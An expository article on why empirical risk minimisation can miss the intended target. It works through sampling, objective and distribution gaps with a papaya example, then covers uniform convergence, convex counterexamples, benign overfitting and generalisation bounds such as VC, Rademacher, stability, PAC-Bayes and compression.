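# Why empirical risk minimisation can converge to the wrong target, and how the gap is diagnosed

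## Empirical risk, population risk and intended risk

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is the principle behind most training of predictive models in statistics and machine learning. Someone collects examples, chooses a set of candidate models and a measure of error, and picks the candidate with the lowest average error on those examples. Least squares and maximum likelihood are both cases of ERM, as Vapnik pointed out in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*. The chosen model can still disappoint its users. The examples may misrepresent the source they came from, the error minimised in training may differ from the error users care about, or the source may differ from the cases the model is later used on. Distinguishing these problems requires some vocabulary from statistical learning theory, the branch of mathematics that studies when a conclusion from a sample holds beyond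 it.

### Learning from a sample

*Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) starts with a newcomer to an island who wants to predict from colour and softness which papayas in the market will be tasty. The newcomer buys n papayas, notes the colour and softness of each (the input, x), tastes it and records "tasty" or "not tasty" (the label, y). A model f is a rule that turns any x into a predicted label. A loss function ℓ(f(x), y) measures how bad a prediction is. The simplest, the 0–1 loss, is 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one, so its average is an error rate. The squared loss, (y − f(x))², is the usual choice for numerical outcomes. Models that output probabilities usually train on cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the label that occurred.

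The sample comes from an unknown probability distribution P, which gives the chance of meeting each combination of colour, softness and taste in this market. *Statistical Learning Theory* (von Luxburg and Schölkopf, 2008) stresses that P can have any shape. But the theory requires that P stays fixed and that the examples are drawn from it independently (the independent and identically distributed, or "i.i.d.", assumption). That is reasonable for handwritten digits from many writers, but it fails in drug discovery, where tests are expensive and chemists hand-pick the compounds they label. P also allows the same input to have different labels. If 60% of people who are 1.70 metres tall are men, every rule that guesses sex from height alone will be wrong for at least 40% of people of that height.

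The set of candidate models is the hypothesis class, F, and the newcomer has to fix it before looking at the data. It might contain every rule that calls a papaya tasty when its colour and softness fall inside some rectangle. Each rule in F then has two scores:

Empirical risk: R̂(f) = (1/n) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), the average loss on the n examples

Population risk: R(f) = E_P[ℓ(f(x), y)], the expected loss on a fresh draw from P

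We want a low R(f) but can compute only R̂(f), so ERM minimises R̂(f) instead. We write f̂ for the model it returns.

The law of large numbers makes this look sound. It states that the average of many independent draws approaches the expected value, so for any one model the empirical risk approaches the population risk as n grows. Hoeffding's inequality puts a speed on the approach. If the loss always lies between 0 and 1, then for a fixed model f and any margin ε,

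Pr(|R̂(f) − R(f)| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nε²)

With 10,000 examples, the chance that the sample error rate differs from the population error rate by 2 percentage points or more is at most about 1 in 1,500. This bound depends on the range of the loss, but not on the number of colours a papaya can have or the shape of P. MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* gives the general form, in which the exponent is −2nε²/B² for losses in an interval of width B. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, since a model can assign a probability near zero to what then happens, so the inequality does not cover it unless someone caps the loss.

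The inequality holds for a fixed model, meaning one chosen without looking at the sample, but ERM uses the sample to choose f̂. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf say this is where the method "can go completely wrong". The usual solution is to require uniform convergence, which means that empirical risk approaches population risk for all models in the class at once. Whether this happens depends on how rich the class is.

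### The risk that people care about

Textbooks often call R(f) the "true risk". Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David use "generalization error", "risk" and "true error" as synonyms for it, and describe the distribution behind the sample as a distribution over the world. In the papaya example, R(f) is the right target if the newcomer will keep buying from the same market and the recorded label is what the newcomer wants to predict. In many applications, one or both of these conditions fail.

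Let z be the outcome that matters, which may differ from the recorded label y. Let L be the loss that matters, and Q the distribution of cases on which people will use the model. The intended risk of f is E_Q[L(f(x), z)]. P has to describe x, y and z together for the comparison to make sense, even though the training data contain only x and y. Adding and subtracting the same two terms gives an identity that holds for every model, and in particular for f̂:

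E_Q[L(f̂(x), z)] − R̂(f̂)

= (E_Q[L(f̂(x), z)] − E_P[L(f̂(x), z)])  (distribution gap)

\+ (E_P[L(f̂(x), z)] − E_P[ℓ(f̂(x), y)])  (objective gap)

\+ (E_P[ℓ(f̂(x), y)] − R̂(f̂))  (sampling gap)

Suppose the newcomer hires a taster who likes sharper fruit than the newcomer does, trains a rule on the taster's verdicts, and then uses the rule on the next island. The figures here are invented.

| Papayas | Whose verdict counts | Error rate | Added by |
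|---|---|---|---|
| The n in the sample | Taster's | 2% | |
| All in the market | Taster's | 5% | Sampling gap, 3 points |
| All in the market | Newcomer's | 12% | Objective gap, 7 points |
| All on the next island | Newcomer's | 20% | Distribution gap, 8 points |

The newcomer sees an error rate of 2% but gets one of 20%. The 7 points in the third row also imply that the taster and the newcomer disagree on at least 7% of the market's papayas, because the rule's error rate cannot move by more than the share of labels that change. They may well disagree on more, since some changed labels turn the rule's mistakes into correct answers.

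Any of the gaps can be negative, so a small total is weak evidence that each gap is small. For example, the next island might grow papayas that are easier to judge, and the negative distribution gap would then offset part of the objective gap.

The terms in the sum must also share a unit. If the newcomer had trained on cross-entropy, the empirical risk might be 0.08, and subtracting that from an error rate of 20% would be meaningless. The usual solution is to measure the trained model's error rate on the sample and use error rates throughout. This is valid because the identity holds for any model, however it was produced. But f̂ then no longer minimises the empirical risk used in the sum, and any harm from training on a substitute loss is included in the error rates rather than shown as a separate gap.

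Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) applied the same add-and-subtract step to real systems in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*. They built a new test set for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points. They split the fall into one term for models having adapted to the old test set, one for the difference between the two distributions, and one for random sampling. With 10,000 new images, random sampling could account for about 1 point either way at 95% confidence. They used only the 0–1 loss, so their split has no term for an objective gap.

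A medical example involves both a distribution gap and an objective gap. Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, reanalysed a randomised trial of language models as medical assistants. The models named the right condition in 95% of benchmark cases, where each prompt was a single, complete description written by a doctor. Accuracy was 83% when patients wrote the prompts and 64% when they did so over several turns of conversation. In the trial, where users made the final decision, it was 34%. The first 31 points of the drop come from a change in what the model receives, which is close to a distribution gap. The other 30 come largely from a change in what counts as success, because the user, and not only the model, has to reach the right answer. This is closer to an objective gap, though the match is rough.

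Raman and colleagues warn that such a split depends on the order of the steps. The identity above changes the objective first, on P, and then the distribution, but the reverse order is equally valid. Suppose the rule errs on 9% of the next island's papayas by the taster's standard. Changing the island first and the verdict second then gives a distribution gap of 4 points instead of the table's 8, and an objective gap of 11 instead of 7. The total is 15 in both cases.

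### What more data changes

As the sample grows, the sampling gap shrinks to zero, provided uniform convergence holds for the class. In the example, the 2% and the 5% would move towards each other. The 2% would probably rise, because a long list of papayas is harder to fit than a short one.

The other two gaps contain no sample average, so they depend on the sample only through the fitted model f̂, which approaches the model in F with the lowest population risk. A theorem in lecture notes from Stanford University states this precisely for maximum likelihood, which is ERM with the loss −log f(x|θ), where f(x|θ) is the probability density that a model with parameters θ assigns to x. Suppose the data come from a density g that may lie outside the family of models. The expected log-likelihood equals a constant minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's density is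 from g. If a single θ* minimises that divergence, then under some regularity conditions the estimate converges to θ* as n grows, even if g lies outside the family. The limit θ* depends on g and the family of models, not on Q or the intended loss.

So the 7 points and the 8 points settle at whatever values they have for the population minimiser. Those values may be a little lower than before, or higher. A million more papayas from the same market, judged by the same taster, would give the newcomer a very precise version of the rule that suits that taster in that market. (If several models tie for the lowest population risk, the other two gaps need not settle at all, because the tied models can behave differently on Q.)

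The objective gap at the learned model also doesn't measure how much accuracy was lost by minimising the wrong quantity. Suppose the taster shares the newcomer's preferences but mislabels one papaya in ten at random. A rule with a real error rate of e then has an error rate of 0.1 + 0.8e against the taster's labels. A perfect rule would have an error rate of 10% against those labels, so its objective gap would be minus 10 points. But the rules rank in the same order under both sets of labels, so ERM with enough data still finds the best one. Suppose, in a different case, that one rule is wrong on 5% of papayas by either person's verdict, and another is wrong on 6% by the taster's and 1% by the newcomer's. ERM selects the first rule, which has an objective gap of zero, although its error rate for the newcomer is 4 points higher than the second rule's.

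### Small gaps, low risks and consistency

By the usual definition, a model generalises well when its empirical risk is close to its population risk, even if both are high. On an island where 70% of papayas are tasty, the rule "no papaya is tasty" is wrong about 70% of the time on any large sample and 70% of the time across the island. The rule is useless, but it generalises well by this definition because its sampling gap is practically nil.

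How low the population risk can go depends on two further quantities. Let f_F be the model in F with the lowest population risk, and let f_Bayes be the best predictor of any kind, inside F or outside it. For the 0–1 loss with two labels, f_Bayes simply predicts whichever label is more probable given x. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf divide the distance between the learned model and this ideal as follows:

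R(f̂) − R(f_Bayes) = (R(f̂) − R(f_F)) + (R(f_F) − R(f_Bayes))

The first bracket is the estimation error, also known as excess risk or regret, which arises because the learner picks a rule from F using a finite sample. The second is the approximation error, which arises because the choice is restricted to F. If the best rectangle errs on 4% of the market's papayas and the best possible rule on 3%, the newcomer's 5% consists of 1 point of estimation error, 1 point of approximation error and 3 points that no rule using only colour and softness could remove. A richer class lowers the approximation error and tends to raise the estimation error.

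Estimation error and the sampling gap are easy to confuse because both come from the finite sample. The sampling gap (3 points in the example) is the difference between one model's scores on the sample and on the population, whereas estimation error (1 point) is the difference between two models' scores on the population.

Approximation error is common and often deliberate. Van der Laan (2026), in *A Researcher's Guide to Empirical Risk Minimization*, treats the class as a working model that need not contain the best predictor. For example, a researcher may fit straight lines knowing that the relation is curved. The best predictor depends on both the loss and P. Under squared loss, it is the average of y under P among cases with the same x, and under cross-entropy, it is the probability under P of the label given x.

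Von Luxburg and Schölkopf distinguish two senses of consistency that many writers conflate. A method is consistent with respect to F if, for every ε > 0, the probability that R(f̂) exceeds R(f_F) by more than ε goes to zero as n grows. It is Bayes-consistent if the same holds with R(f_Bayes) in place of R(f_F). Consistency with respect to F requires only the estimation error to vanish, while Bayes-consistency also requires the approximation error to vanish, so ERM over a fixed class can be consistent with respect to F without ever being Bayes-consistent.

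The nearest-neighbour method, which gives each new case the label of the most similar training example, can fail to converge to the lowest possible error rate. If every label is "+1" with probability 0.9, whatever the input, the best predictor always predicts "+1" and errs 10% of the time. The nearest neighbour has the rare label one time in ten, and the method's error rate stays near 18% however large the sample. A majority vote among the k nearest examples fixes this if k grows with the sample size n, but more slowly than n. Charles Stone proved in 1977 that the vote is then universally consistent, meaning Bayes-consistent for every distribution P.

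"Universal" here means that the guarantee holds for any distribution P, provided the method is used on the same P it learned from. The definition involves a single distribution, label and loss. So do the conditions that Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, list for reading a test score as an estimate of expected error: test data independent of the model, i.i.d. draws, and enough of them. Anyone making claims about another distribution or label must state and defend further assumptions. For example, a universally consistent method that learns from the taster's verdicts will converge, given enough fruit, to the best possible forecast of the taster's verdict on a papaya from that market.

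## How a minimiser can fit the sample and miss the population

Suppose the newcomer tastes the papayas in person and will keep buying from the same market. Then the recorded label is the one that matters and P equals Q, so only the sampling gap remains. Hoeffding's inequality bounds that gap only for a model chosen before seeing the data.

For such a model the n losses are independent draws with mean R(f), and lucky and unlucky draws tend to cancel. ERM selects a model by its average loss on those same n examples, which favours models whose draws were lucky. Suppose 1,000 rules each label every combination of colour and softness "tasty" or "not tasty" by independent coin tosses. Each rule is wrong on about half of the market's papayas. On a sample of ten papayas, no two alike, a given rule has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right, but there is a 62% chance that at least one of the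 1,000 does. ERM then returns such a rule, with an empirical risk of zero and a population risk of about 50%. Hoeffding's inequality puts the chance of so large a gap below 1.4% for any rule named in advance. That bound holds for each of the 1,000 rules separately, but it does not apply to a rule selected using the sample.

### The memorising classifier

Von Luxburg and Schölkopf give an example in which the failure is certain, however large the sample. The input x is a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and its label is −1 below 0.5 and +1 from 0.5 upwards. There is no noise, so a perfect rule exists. The memorising classifier stores the sample, returns the stored label for any x in it, and predicts +1 for every other x.

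This classifier makes no errors on the sample, so it minimises empirical risk over the class of all functions. A fresh x matches a stored one with probability zero, so the classifier almost always predicts +1 and is wrong half the time. A larger sample only adds stored points, so the population risk is 1/2 whether n is 10 or 10 million.

The perfect rule also has zero empirical risk, so ERM does not favour it. Suppose we shrink F to threshold rules, which predict −1 below some number t and +1 from t upwards. Every minimiser then has its threshold between the largest example below 0.5 and the smallest one above it. With 1,000 examples, those two points are about 0.002 apart on average, and the minimiser's error rate is smaller than that distance.

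### Why uniform convergence is enough

Let D be the largest difference between empirical and population risk, in either direction, over all models in F. As before, f_F is the model in F with the lowest population risk. The excess risk of ERM's choice splits into three parts:

R(f̂) − R(f_F)

= (R(f̂) − R̂(f̂))

\+ (R̂(f̂) − R̂(f_F))

\+ (R̂(f_F) − R(f_F))

The first and third brackets are each at most D, by the definition of D. The second is zero or negative, because no model in F has a lower empirical risk than f̂. So the excess risk is at most 2D. Under uniform convergence, D goes to zero in probability, so the excess risk does too, and ERM is consistent with respect to F. For example, if every rule's error rate on the sample is within 2 percentage points of its rate in the market, ERM's choice is at most 4 percentage points worse than the best rule available. In the memorising example,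 D never falls below 1/2.

The third bracket concerns f_F, which doesn't depend on the sample, so Hoeffding's inequality is enough to bound it. Only the first bracket needs a bound that holds for every model in the class, and that bound only has to rule out models whose risk on the sample is much lower than their risk on the population.

### The converse and its exceptions

Vapnik and Chervonenkis also proved a converse, which von Luxburg and Schölkopf state without qualification: ERM is consistent only if uniform convergence holds. The exact theorem needs a further condition, as Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues (2010) explain in *Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence*. If we add to any class a model whose loss is lower than every other model's on every possible example, ERM always picks that model, which also has the lowest true risk. ERM is then consistent even if the other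 models' empirical risks do not converge uniformly to their true risks.

Vapnik excluded such trivial cases by requiring what he called strict consistency, which means that ERM must still work after the good models are removed. For every number c, the lowest empirical risk among models with R(f) ≥ c must converge in probability to the lowest population risk among those models. For each fixed distribution P, strict consistency is equivalent to uniform convergence in the one direction that the proof above needed.

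In two-label classification with the 0–1 loss, no model can dominate in this way, because a very rich class always contains many other models with no errors on the sample. Call a problem learnable if some method brings the excess risk to zero at a rate that covers every P at once. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues recall the much stronger result that a classification problem of this kind is learnable exactly when uniform convergence holds, and that ERM then learns it. The same is true of regression with bounded squared loss. (The nearest-neighbour vote converges for every P, but it is not a counterexample because no single rate covers them all.) So if ERM fails on one of these problems, no other method can guarantee a rate that covers every P.

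### Convex problems on which ERM fails

Outside classification and regression, this equivalence fails. The standard counterexamples come from stochastic convex optimisation, where a model is a vector w of d numbers with length at most 1, and each example i has a loss function ℓᵢ(w). Each loss is convex, meaning that a straight line between two points on its graph never runs below the graph, and its value changes by no more than the distance w moves. Because of convexity, an optimiser cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum.

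Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider finding the centre of a cloud of points when each example hides each coordinate independently with probability 1/2. The loss of an estimate w is its distance from the point, counting only visible coordinates. All the points sit at the origin, so w = 0 has zero loss and is the right answer. But if the dimension d is larger than 2ⁿ, then with probability above 63% at least one coordinate stays hidden in all n examples. Moving w one unit from the origin along that coordinate leaves the empirical risk at zero. On a fresh example the coordinate is visible with probability 1/2, so the population risk of the moved vector is 1/2.

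The origin is also a minimiser here, so a sensible way to break ties could avoid the failure. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show that ERM can fail even without ties, by adding a small term that pulls every coordinate towards 1. In the infinite-dimensional version of the problem, the minimiser is then unique and has a population risk of at least 1/2 at every sample size, while the origin has a risk of 0.01.

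This construction needs more than a million coordinates for 20 examples. *Generalization of ERM in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Feldman, 2016) reduced this to 6n coordinates for n examples, or 120 for 20. Feldman starts from a set of at least 2^(d/6) directions in d dimensions, no two of which point nearly the same way. Each example is a random subset that includes every direction with probability 1/2. The loss of a unit vector along one of these directions is 1 if the example's subset includes it and 1/2 if not, so its population risk is 3/4. The origin always has a loss of 1/2, which is the lowest possible.

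The probability that any one direction is in none of the n subsets is 2⁻ⁿ. There are at least 2^(d/6) directions, so when n is at most d/6, the chance that at least one is in none of the subsets is above one half. Such a direction has the same loss as the origin on the sample, but its population loss is higher by 1/4. Feldman proved a similar result for smooth losses, with a difference of 1/128, and showed that a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of w's coordinates does not help. He left open whether the bad minimiser could be the only one in so few dimensions.

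### When every minimiser fails

Burla and Livni (2026) settled the question in *All ERMs Can Fail in Stochastic Convex Optimization*. For every n, they construct a convex problem in dimension 6n whose empirical risk minimiser is unique and, with probability at least 1/2, has excess risk above a fixed constant. The same holds for every w whose empirical risk is within order n^(−3/2) of the minimum. This second result is also new, since in the earlier unique-minimiser example some good solutions had empirical risk exponentially close to the minimum.

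Adding random noise to Feldman's loss would move the minimiser away from the origin, but the noise can't be aimed in the bad direction, because that direction depends on the sample and is unknown until the examples are drawn. Burla and Livni get round this by designing a loss that provides the missing information. There are 2n equally likely examples, so a sample of n misses at least half of them. The vector w has a "message" part with 2n coordinates and a "code" part with 4n.

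One term in the loss pushes the message part towards a record of the sample, with negative entries for the examples that occurred and positive entries for the rest. An error-correcting code, which assigns well-separated vectors to different patterns of signs, gives each possible record its own direction in the code part. A linking term finds the record that best matches the message part and lowers the loss when the code part moves in the matching direction. This term is convex because it is a maximum of linear functions. A version of Feldman's loss then penalises that direction on exactly the examples that the sample missed, so the penalty doesn't affect the training loss but applies to at least half of the population. Small quadratic terms make the minimiser unique.

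For approximate minimisers, the proof gives a constant below 0.0001, which is tiny for a loss that can vary by as much as 2. The theorem matters because this constant doesn't shrink as n and the dimension grow together.

### Why other methods still learn

These problems are still learnable. Regularised ERM minimises R̂(w) + (λ/2)‖w‖², where ‖w‖ is the length of w and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose replacing one training example moves the minimiser by a distance r. The penalty gives the objective a curvature of at least λ, so the move raises the original objective by at least (λ/2)r². Only one of the n loss terms has changed, so the move can raise the original objective by at most 2r/n. Hence r is at most 4/(λn).

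A stable model, meaning one that depends little on any single training example, does about as well on a fresh example as on one from its training sample. The penalty also moves w away from the best solution, which raises the loss by at most λ/2. If λ is of order 1/√n, both this increase and the gap between training and fresh examples are of order 1/√n, whatever the dimension. Burla and Livni's loss has some curvature without the penalty, but only of order n^(−3/2). With that value for λ, the limit on r is of order √n, which is too large to restrict vectors of length at most 1.

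The regularised problem also shows that ERM can succeed without uniform convergence in non-trivial cases. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add the penalty to the hidden-coordinate loss and treat the sum as a new loss. ERM on this loss is consistent, yet at every sample size some vector along a hidden coordinate has a sampling gap of 1/2. This does not contradict Vapnik's theorem, because ERM is not strictly consistent here. To characterise learnability in general, they use stability instead of uniform convergence. They show that a problem is learnable exactly when some stable method comes ever closer to minimising the empirical risk as the sample grows.

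Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) succeeds in a different way, by making a single pass through the sample. It takes one example at a time and moves w a short step in the direction that lowers that example's loss. Since the current w doesn't depend on the new example, the step points, on average, in a direction that lowers the population risk. *Learning From An Optimization Viewpoint* (Sridharan, 2012) compares this kind of method with ERM on a convex problem where ERM has no guarantee but this kind of method does. Burla and Livni note that SGD's output need not even approximately minimise the empirical risk.

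Gradient descent on the whole sample is different because it keeps reusing the same examples. After T steps of size η, with ηT above √n, its excess risk on Burla and Livni's problems is at least of order √(ηT/n^1.5), up to a constant ceiling. Long training therefore adds excess risk that a shorter run avoids. With 10,000 examples and ignoring constants, every solution within 0.000001 of the minimum fails, while some solution within 0.01 always predicts well. Nobody has yet settled what happens between those two tolerances.

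These results concern the worst case, as Burla and Livni acknowledge. Their theorem constructs a special problem for each n, and a much larger sample would remove the failure on any one of those problems, since they give the worst-case excess risk of ERM as roughly d/n + 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors. Their lower bounds don't cover smooth losses. And when w affects the loss only through a weighted sum of bounded features, as in ordinary linear prediction, uniform convergence holds in any dimension. The results do show that convexity and a near-perfect fit together don't guarantee good predictions.

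### Networks that fit random labels

Neural networks present the opposite puzzle, since they often predict well where the classical argument gives no reason to expect it. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained image classifiers on CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. They then replaced every training label with a random one and trained again, with the same architecture and the same optimiser settings. These are the results for a network with about 1.6 million parameters and no explicit regularisation:

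| Training labels | Accuracy on training images | Accuracy on test images |
|---|---|---|
| True | 100% | 85.75% |
| Random | 100% | 9.78% |

The sampling gap is about 14 points with true labels and 90 with random labels. Training on random labels took only a small constant factor longer, and networks could also fit images made of random pixels. On ImageNet, a network reached 95.2% training accuracy on about a million images randomly labelled from 1,000 categories.

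A guarantee that covers every network in the class, whatever the labels, must cover the result in the second row, so it cannot ensure the result in the first. These networks are not limited in the way that made a guarantee possible for the threshold rules. The usual additions to training don't supply such a limit either. Random cropping of the images and a penalty on large weights raised test accuracy from 85.75% to 89.05%, so most of the accuracy did not depend on them. Several networks also fitted the random labels with such penalties on. Zhang and colleagues conclude that explicit regularisation is neither necessary nor sufficient for a small gap between training and test error.

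The network in the second row had an excess risk close to zero despite the gap of 90 points, because no predictor can exceed 10% accuracy on fresh cases when there are ten categories and the labels are random.

### Harmless and harmful fitting

In benign overfitting, a model fits noisy data exactly and still predicts almost as well as the best model, so a large sampling gap can also occur with a small excess risk. If chance alone flips 10% of the labels, every model has a population risk of at least 10%, and a model with zero training error has a sampling gap at least that large. Its excess risk can still be near zero, which is why the overfitting is called benign.

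The memorising classifier can be changed so that it still fits every noisy label but has the lowest attainable population risk. The new version returns the stored label at stored points, as before, and follows the best possible rule everywhere else. The stored points have probability zero, so their noisy labels don't affect the population risk. The two versions belong to the same class and have the same training error, and they differ only in what they predict away from the sample. Building the second version would require already knowing the best rule, but some practical methods come close to it. The nearest-neighbour method is an intermediate case, since it fits its sample perfectly and ends up at 18% error where 10% was possible.

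In linear regression the mechanism is well understood. Suppose a few input coordinates carry the signal and q others are irrelevant, with q larger than n. Many weight vectors then fit the data exactly, and a common choice is the shortest. It can use the irrelevant coordinates to reproduce the noise in the labels. If those coordinates are independent Gaussians of equal variance and the noise has variance σ², the shortest weights that reproduce the noise add

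σ² · n/(q − n − 1)

to the expected squared error on a fresh case. With 1,000 examples and 100,000 irrelevant coordinates, the addition is about 1% of σ². With 1,100 irrelevant coordinates it is about ten times σ². Spread over very many coordinates, the fitted noise mostly cancels on new inputs, and squeezed into few it ruins the predictions. The irrelevant coordinates also need a low variance, or the shortest solution would use them to fit the signal too.

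*Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) uses the same split between signal and noise-fitting coordinates. It shows that the outcome depends on how one measures the length of the weight vector and can differ greatly between Gaussian and other inputs. Stability doesn't explain these cases. *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems* (2026) points out that replacing one example can change the fitted predictor noticeably, though mostly in directions that contribute little to the average error.

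It is unclear how far this carries over to the networks of Zhang and colleagues. According to *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026), almost all proofs of benign overfitting in neural networks need inputs with many more dimensions than there are training examples. A CIFAR10 image has only 3,072 dimensions (32 by 32 pixels in three colours), while the training set has 50,000 images.

A popular explanation is that training prefers the simplest of the models that fit. In linear regression, this means specifically that SGD tends towards solutions of small norm. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) object in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that the classical theorems concern the simplicity of a class of models, while the new accounts rely on properties of a single model, such as a small norm, and that no comparable theorem links those properties to good prediction. The objection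 seems right about general guarantees. The regression formula above does connect a small norm to low error, but only under assumptions about how the inputs are distributed.

So whether an exact fit does harm depends on which minimiser the training method returns and how well its predictions between the sample points match P. The training loss measures neither. It was practically zero in both runs in the table, and the difference between 14% and 90% error appeared only on images the networks had not trained on.

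## How bounds on the sampling gap are derived and how tight they are

A generalisation bound is an upper limit on the sampling gap, calculated from the training sample alone. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample, the population risk of the learned model exceeds its empirical risk by at most a penalty that shrinks with n and grows with some measure of how much freedom training had in choosing the model. A bound is vacuous when it guarantees only what was already known without data, such as an error rate of at most 100%.

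### From one model to many

For a fixed model and a loss between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality in one direction puts the chance that R(f) − R̂(f) reaches ε at no more than exp(−2nε²). Suppose F contains N models. The chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their chances, a fact known as the union bound. So the chance that any of the N models has a gap of ε or more is at most N · exp(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every model in F satisfies

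R(f) ≤ R̂(f) + √( (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) )

Since this holds for every model at once, it holds for whichever one ERM picks. With δ = 0.05, the penalty for the 1,000 coin-toss rules and ten papayas is 0.70, which is consistent with the gap of 0.5 that ERM produced there. With 10,000 papayas the penalty is 0.022, and going from a thousand rules to a million raises it only to 0.029, because it depends on N only through its logarithm.

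The union bound is loose when models are similar. Two rules that differ on a single shade of orange have large sampling gaps on almost the same samples, but the bound adds the full probability of a large gap for each rule. For the threshold rules, where t can be any real number, N is infinite and the formula gives no finite bound, although ERM learns that class easily.

### What can replace the number of models

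A sample can only tell models apart if they label it differently. Threshold rules can label n different numbers in just n + 1 ways, depending on where t falls among them. The VC dimension d, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the largest number of points that a class can label in every possible way. It is 1 for threshold rules, since no threshold gives the smaller of two numbers +1 and the larger −1, and it is 4 for rectangles. By a combinatorial result called Sauer's lemma, a class of VC dimension d can label n points in at most (en/d)^d ways once n is at least d. The proof of the bound imagines a second sample of the same size and compares a model's error on the two, so only the labellings of 2n points matter. A union bound over those labellings gives

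R(f) ≤ R̂(f) + √( 8 · (d · ln(2en/d) + ln(2/δ)) / n )

With 10,000 papayas, the penalty is about 0.18 for rectangles and 0.11 for threshold rules, whereas the threshold minimiser's actual error in the noise-free example would average less than 0.0002. The bound is loose partly because it also covers noisy labels. A model with risk above ε fits n examples perfectly with probability at most exp(−εn), so for models with no training errors, the penalty for a finite class of N models is (ln N + ln(1/δ))/n, without the square root.

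For neural networks the VC dimension grows with the number of parameters, p. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan, 2021) summarises the standard result as a penalty of order √(p/n) for n training examples, which makes the bound vacuous once p reaches n. The CIFAR10 network of Zhang and colleagues had about 1.6 million parameters and 50,000 training images, so √(p/n) is 5.7 before any constants.

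Rademacher complexity measures how well the class can match pure noise on the sample at hand. Toss a fair coin for each example to get a sign σᵢ of +1 or −1, find the model whose losses line up best with the signs, and average over the tosses:

Rad(F) = E_σ[ max over f in F of (1/n) · Σ σᵢ · ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) ]

R(f) ≤ R̂(f) + 2 · Rad(F) + 3 · √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

If the class can produce every pattern of errors on the sample, some model errs exactly where the sign is +1. Then Rad(F) is 1/2 and the bound is vacuous. This is essentially the case for networks that can fit random labels. But Rademacher complexity can depend on the size of the weights rather than their number. For linear classifiers, the penalty is of order ‖w‖/(γ√n), where γ is the margin by which the training examples fall on the right side of the boundary. This penalty can be small even with infinitely many parameters.

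Algorithmic stability drops the class and looks at the training method. Suppose replacing one training example never changes the learned model's loss on any case by more than β. Then, on average over samples,

E[ R(f̂) − R̂(f̂) ] ≤ β

This holds because a fresh example and a training example come from the same distribution, so swapping them affects only which of the two the model trained on, and that changes the loss by at most β. In the regularised convex problem of the previous section, replacing an example moved the minimiser by at most 4/(λn), so β is at most that large. With 10,000 examples and λ = 0.01, this bound is 0.04 in any dimension. Versions that hold with high probability add a further term. Deep networks lack the curvature that the 4/(λn) bound relies on, and a useful β is much harder to establish for them.

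PAC-Bayes bounds, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", concern a random choice of model. Someone fixes a distribution π over models before seeing the data. Training then produces another distribution, ρ, and each prediction uses a model drawn from ρ. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, give the standard form for a loss between 0 and 1:

E_ρ[R(f)] ≤ E_ρ[R̂(f)] + √( (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n) )

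KL(ρ‖π) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of ρ from π, so the penalty grows as training moves further from the starting distribution. If ρ is a broad distribution around the trained weights, the divergence can be modest even with a huge number of parameters, but the guarantee covers only the average error of the noisy networks drawn from ρ.

### Counting bits

The compression bound comes from a small change to the union bound. The N models need not have equal shares of the failure probability δ. If model f gets the share δ · π(f), and the values π(f) sum to at most 1, then ln(1/π(f)) takes the place of ln N. Now choose a code that describes each model by a string of bits, with no string forming the beginning of another. Under such a code, shares of 2^(−C) for models described in C bits always sum to at most 1. The bound becomes

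R(f) ≤ R̂(f) + √( (C · ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) )

With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, a model described in 1,000 bits has a penalty of about 0.19. One described in a million bits has a penalty near 5.9, which makes the bound vacuous. The penalty depends mainly on the number of bits per training example. It reaches 1 at about 2.9 bits per example, and keeping it to 0.1 requires about 35 examples per bit. Stored at the usual 32 bits per parameter, the CIFAR10 network takes up about 1,000 bits per training image.

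We have to fix the code for describing models before we look at the sample. Otherwise we could train any network and then assign it the one-bit name "1". But the bound doesn't restrict how we find the model. The search can use enormous networks and any amount of computing, as long as the final model has a short description in that code.

### Bounds that grow with the data

After the random-label experiment, many researchers tried to bound only the networks that SGD actually finds. The weights of these networks might be modest in size or stay close to their random starting values, and a bound could then use a norm of the weights instead of the parameter count. The turning point for this programme was Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*. They trained fully connected networks of depth 5 and width 1,024 on the handwritten-digit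 dataset MNIST, using one example per step. To make runs with different n comparable, they stopped each run when the network scored the correct label at least 10 higher than any other label on 99% of the training digits.

As the number of training examples n grew, test error fell as n^(−0.43), while two published bounds grew as n^0.68. Ten times as much data therefore cut the error to about 37% of its earlier value and made the bounds nearly five times larger. The bounds grew despite having √n in the denominator because their numerators grew faster. The distance of the weights from their starting values rose at least as fast as n^0.4. A layer's spectral norm is the most it can stretch its input, and the product of these norms across layers rose roughly in proportion to n.

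People already knew that these bounds were huge, but the bounds also rose as the error fell. A huge bound could still help to explain generalisation if it fell with the error. The old parameter-counting bound at least shrinks as n grows.

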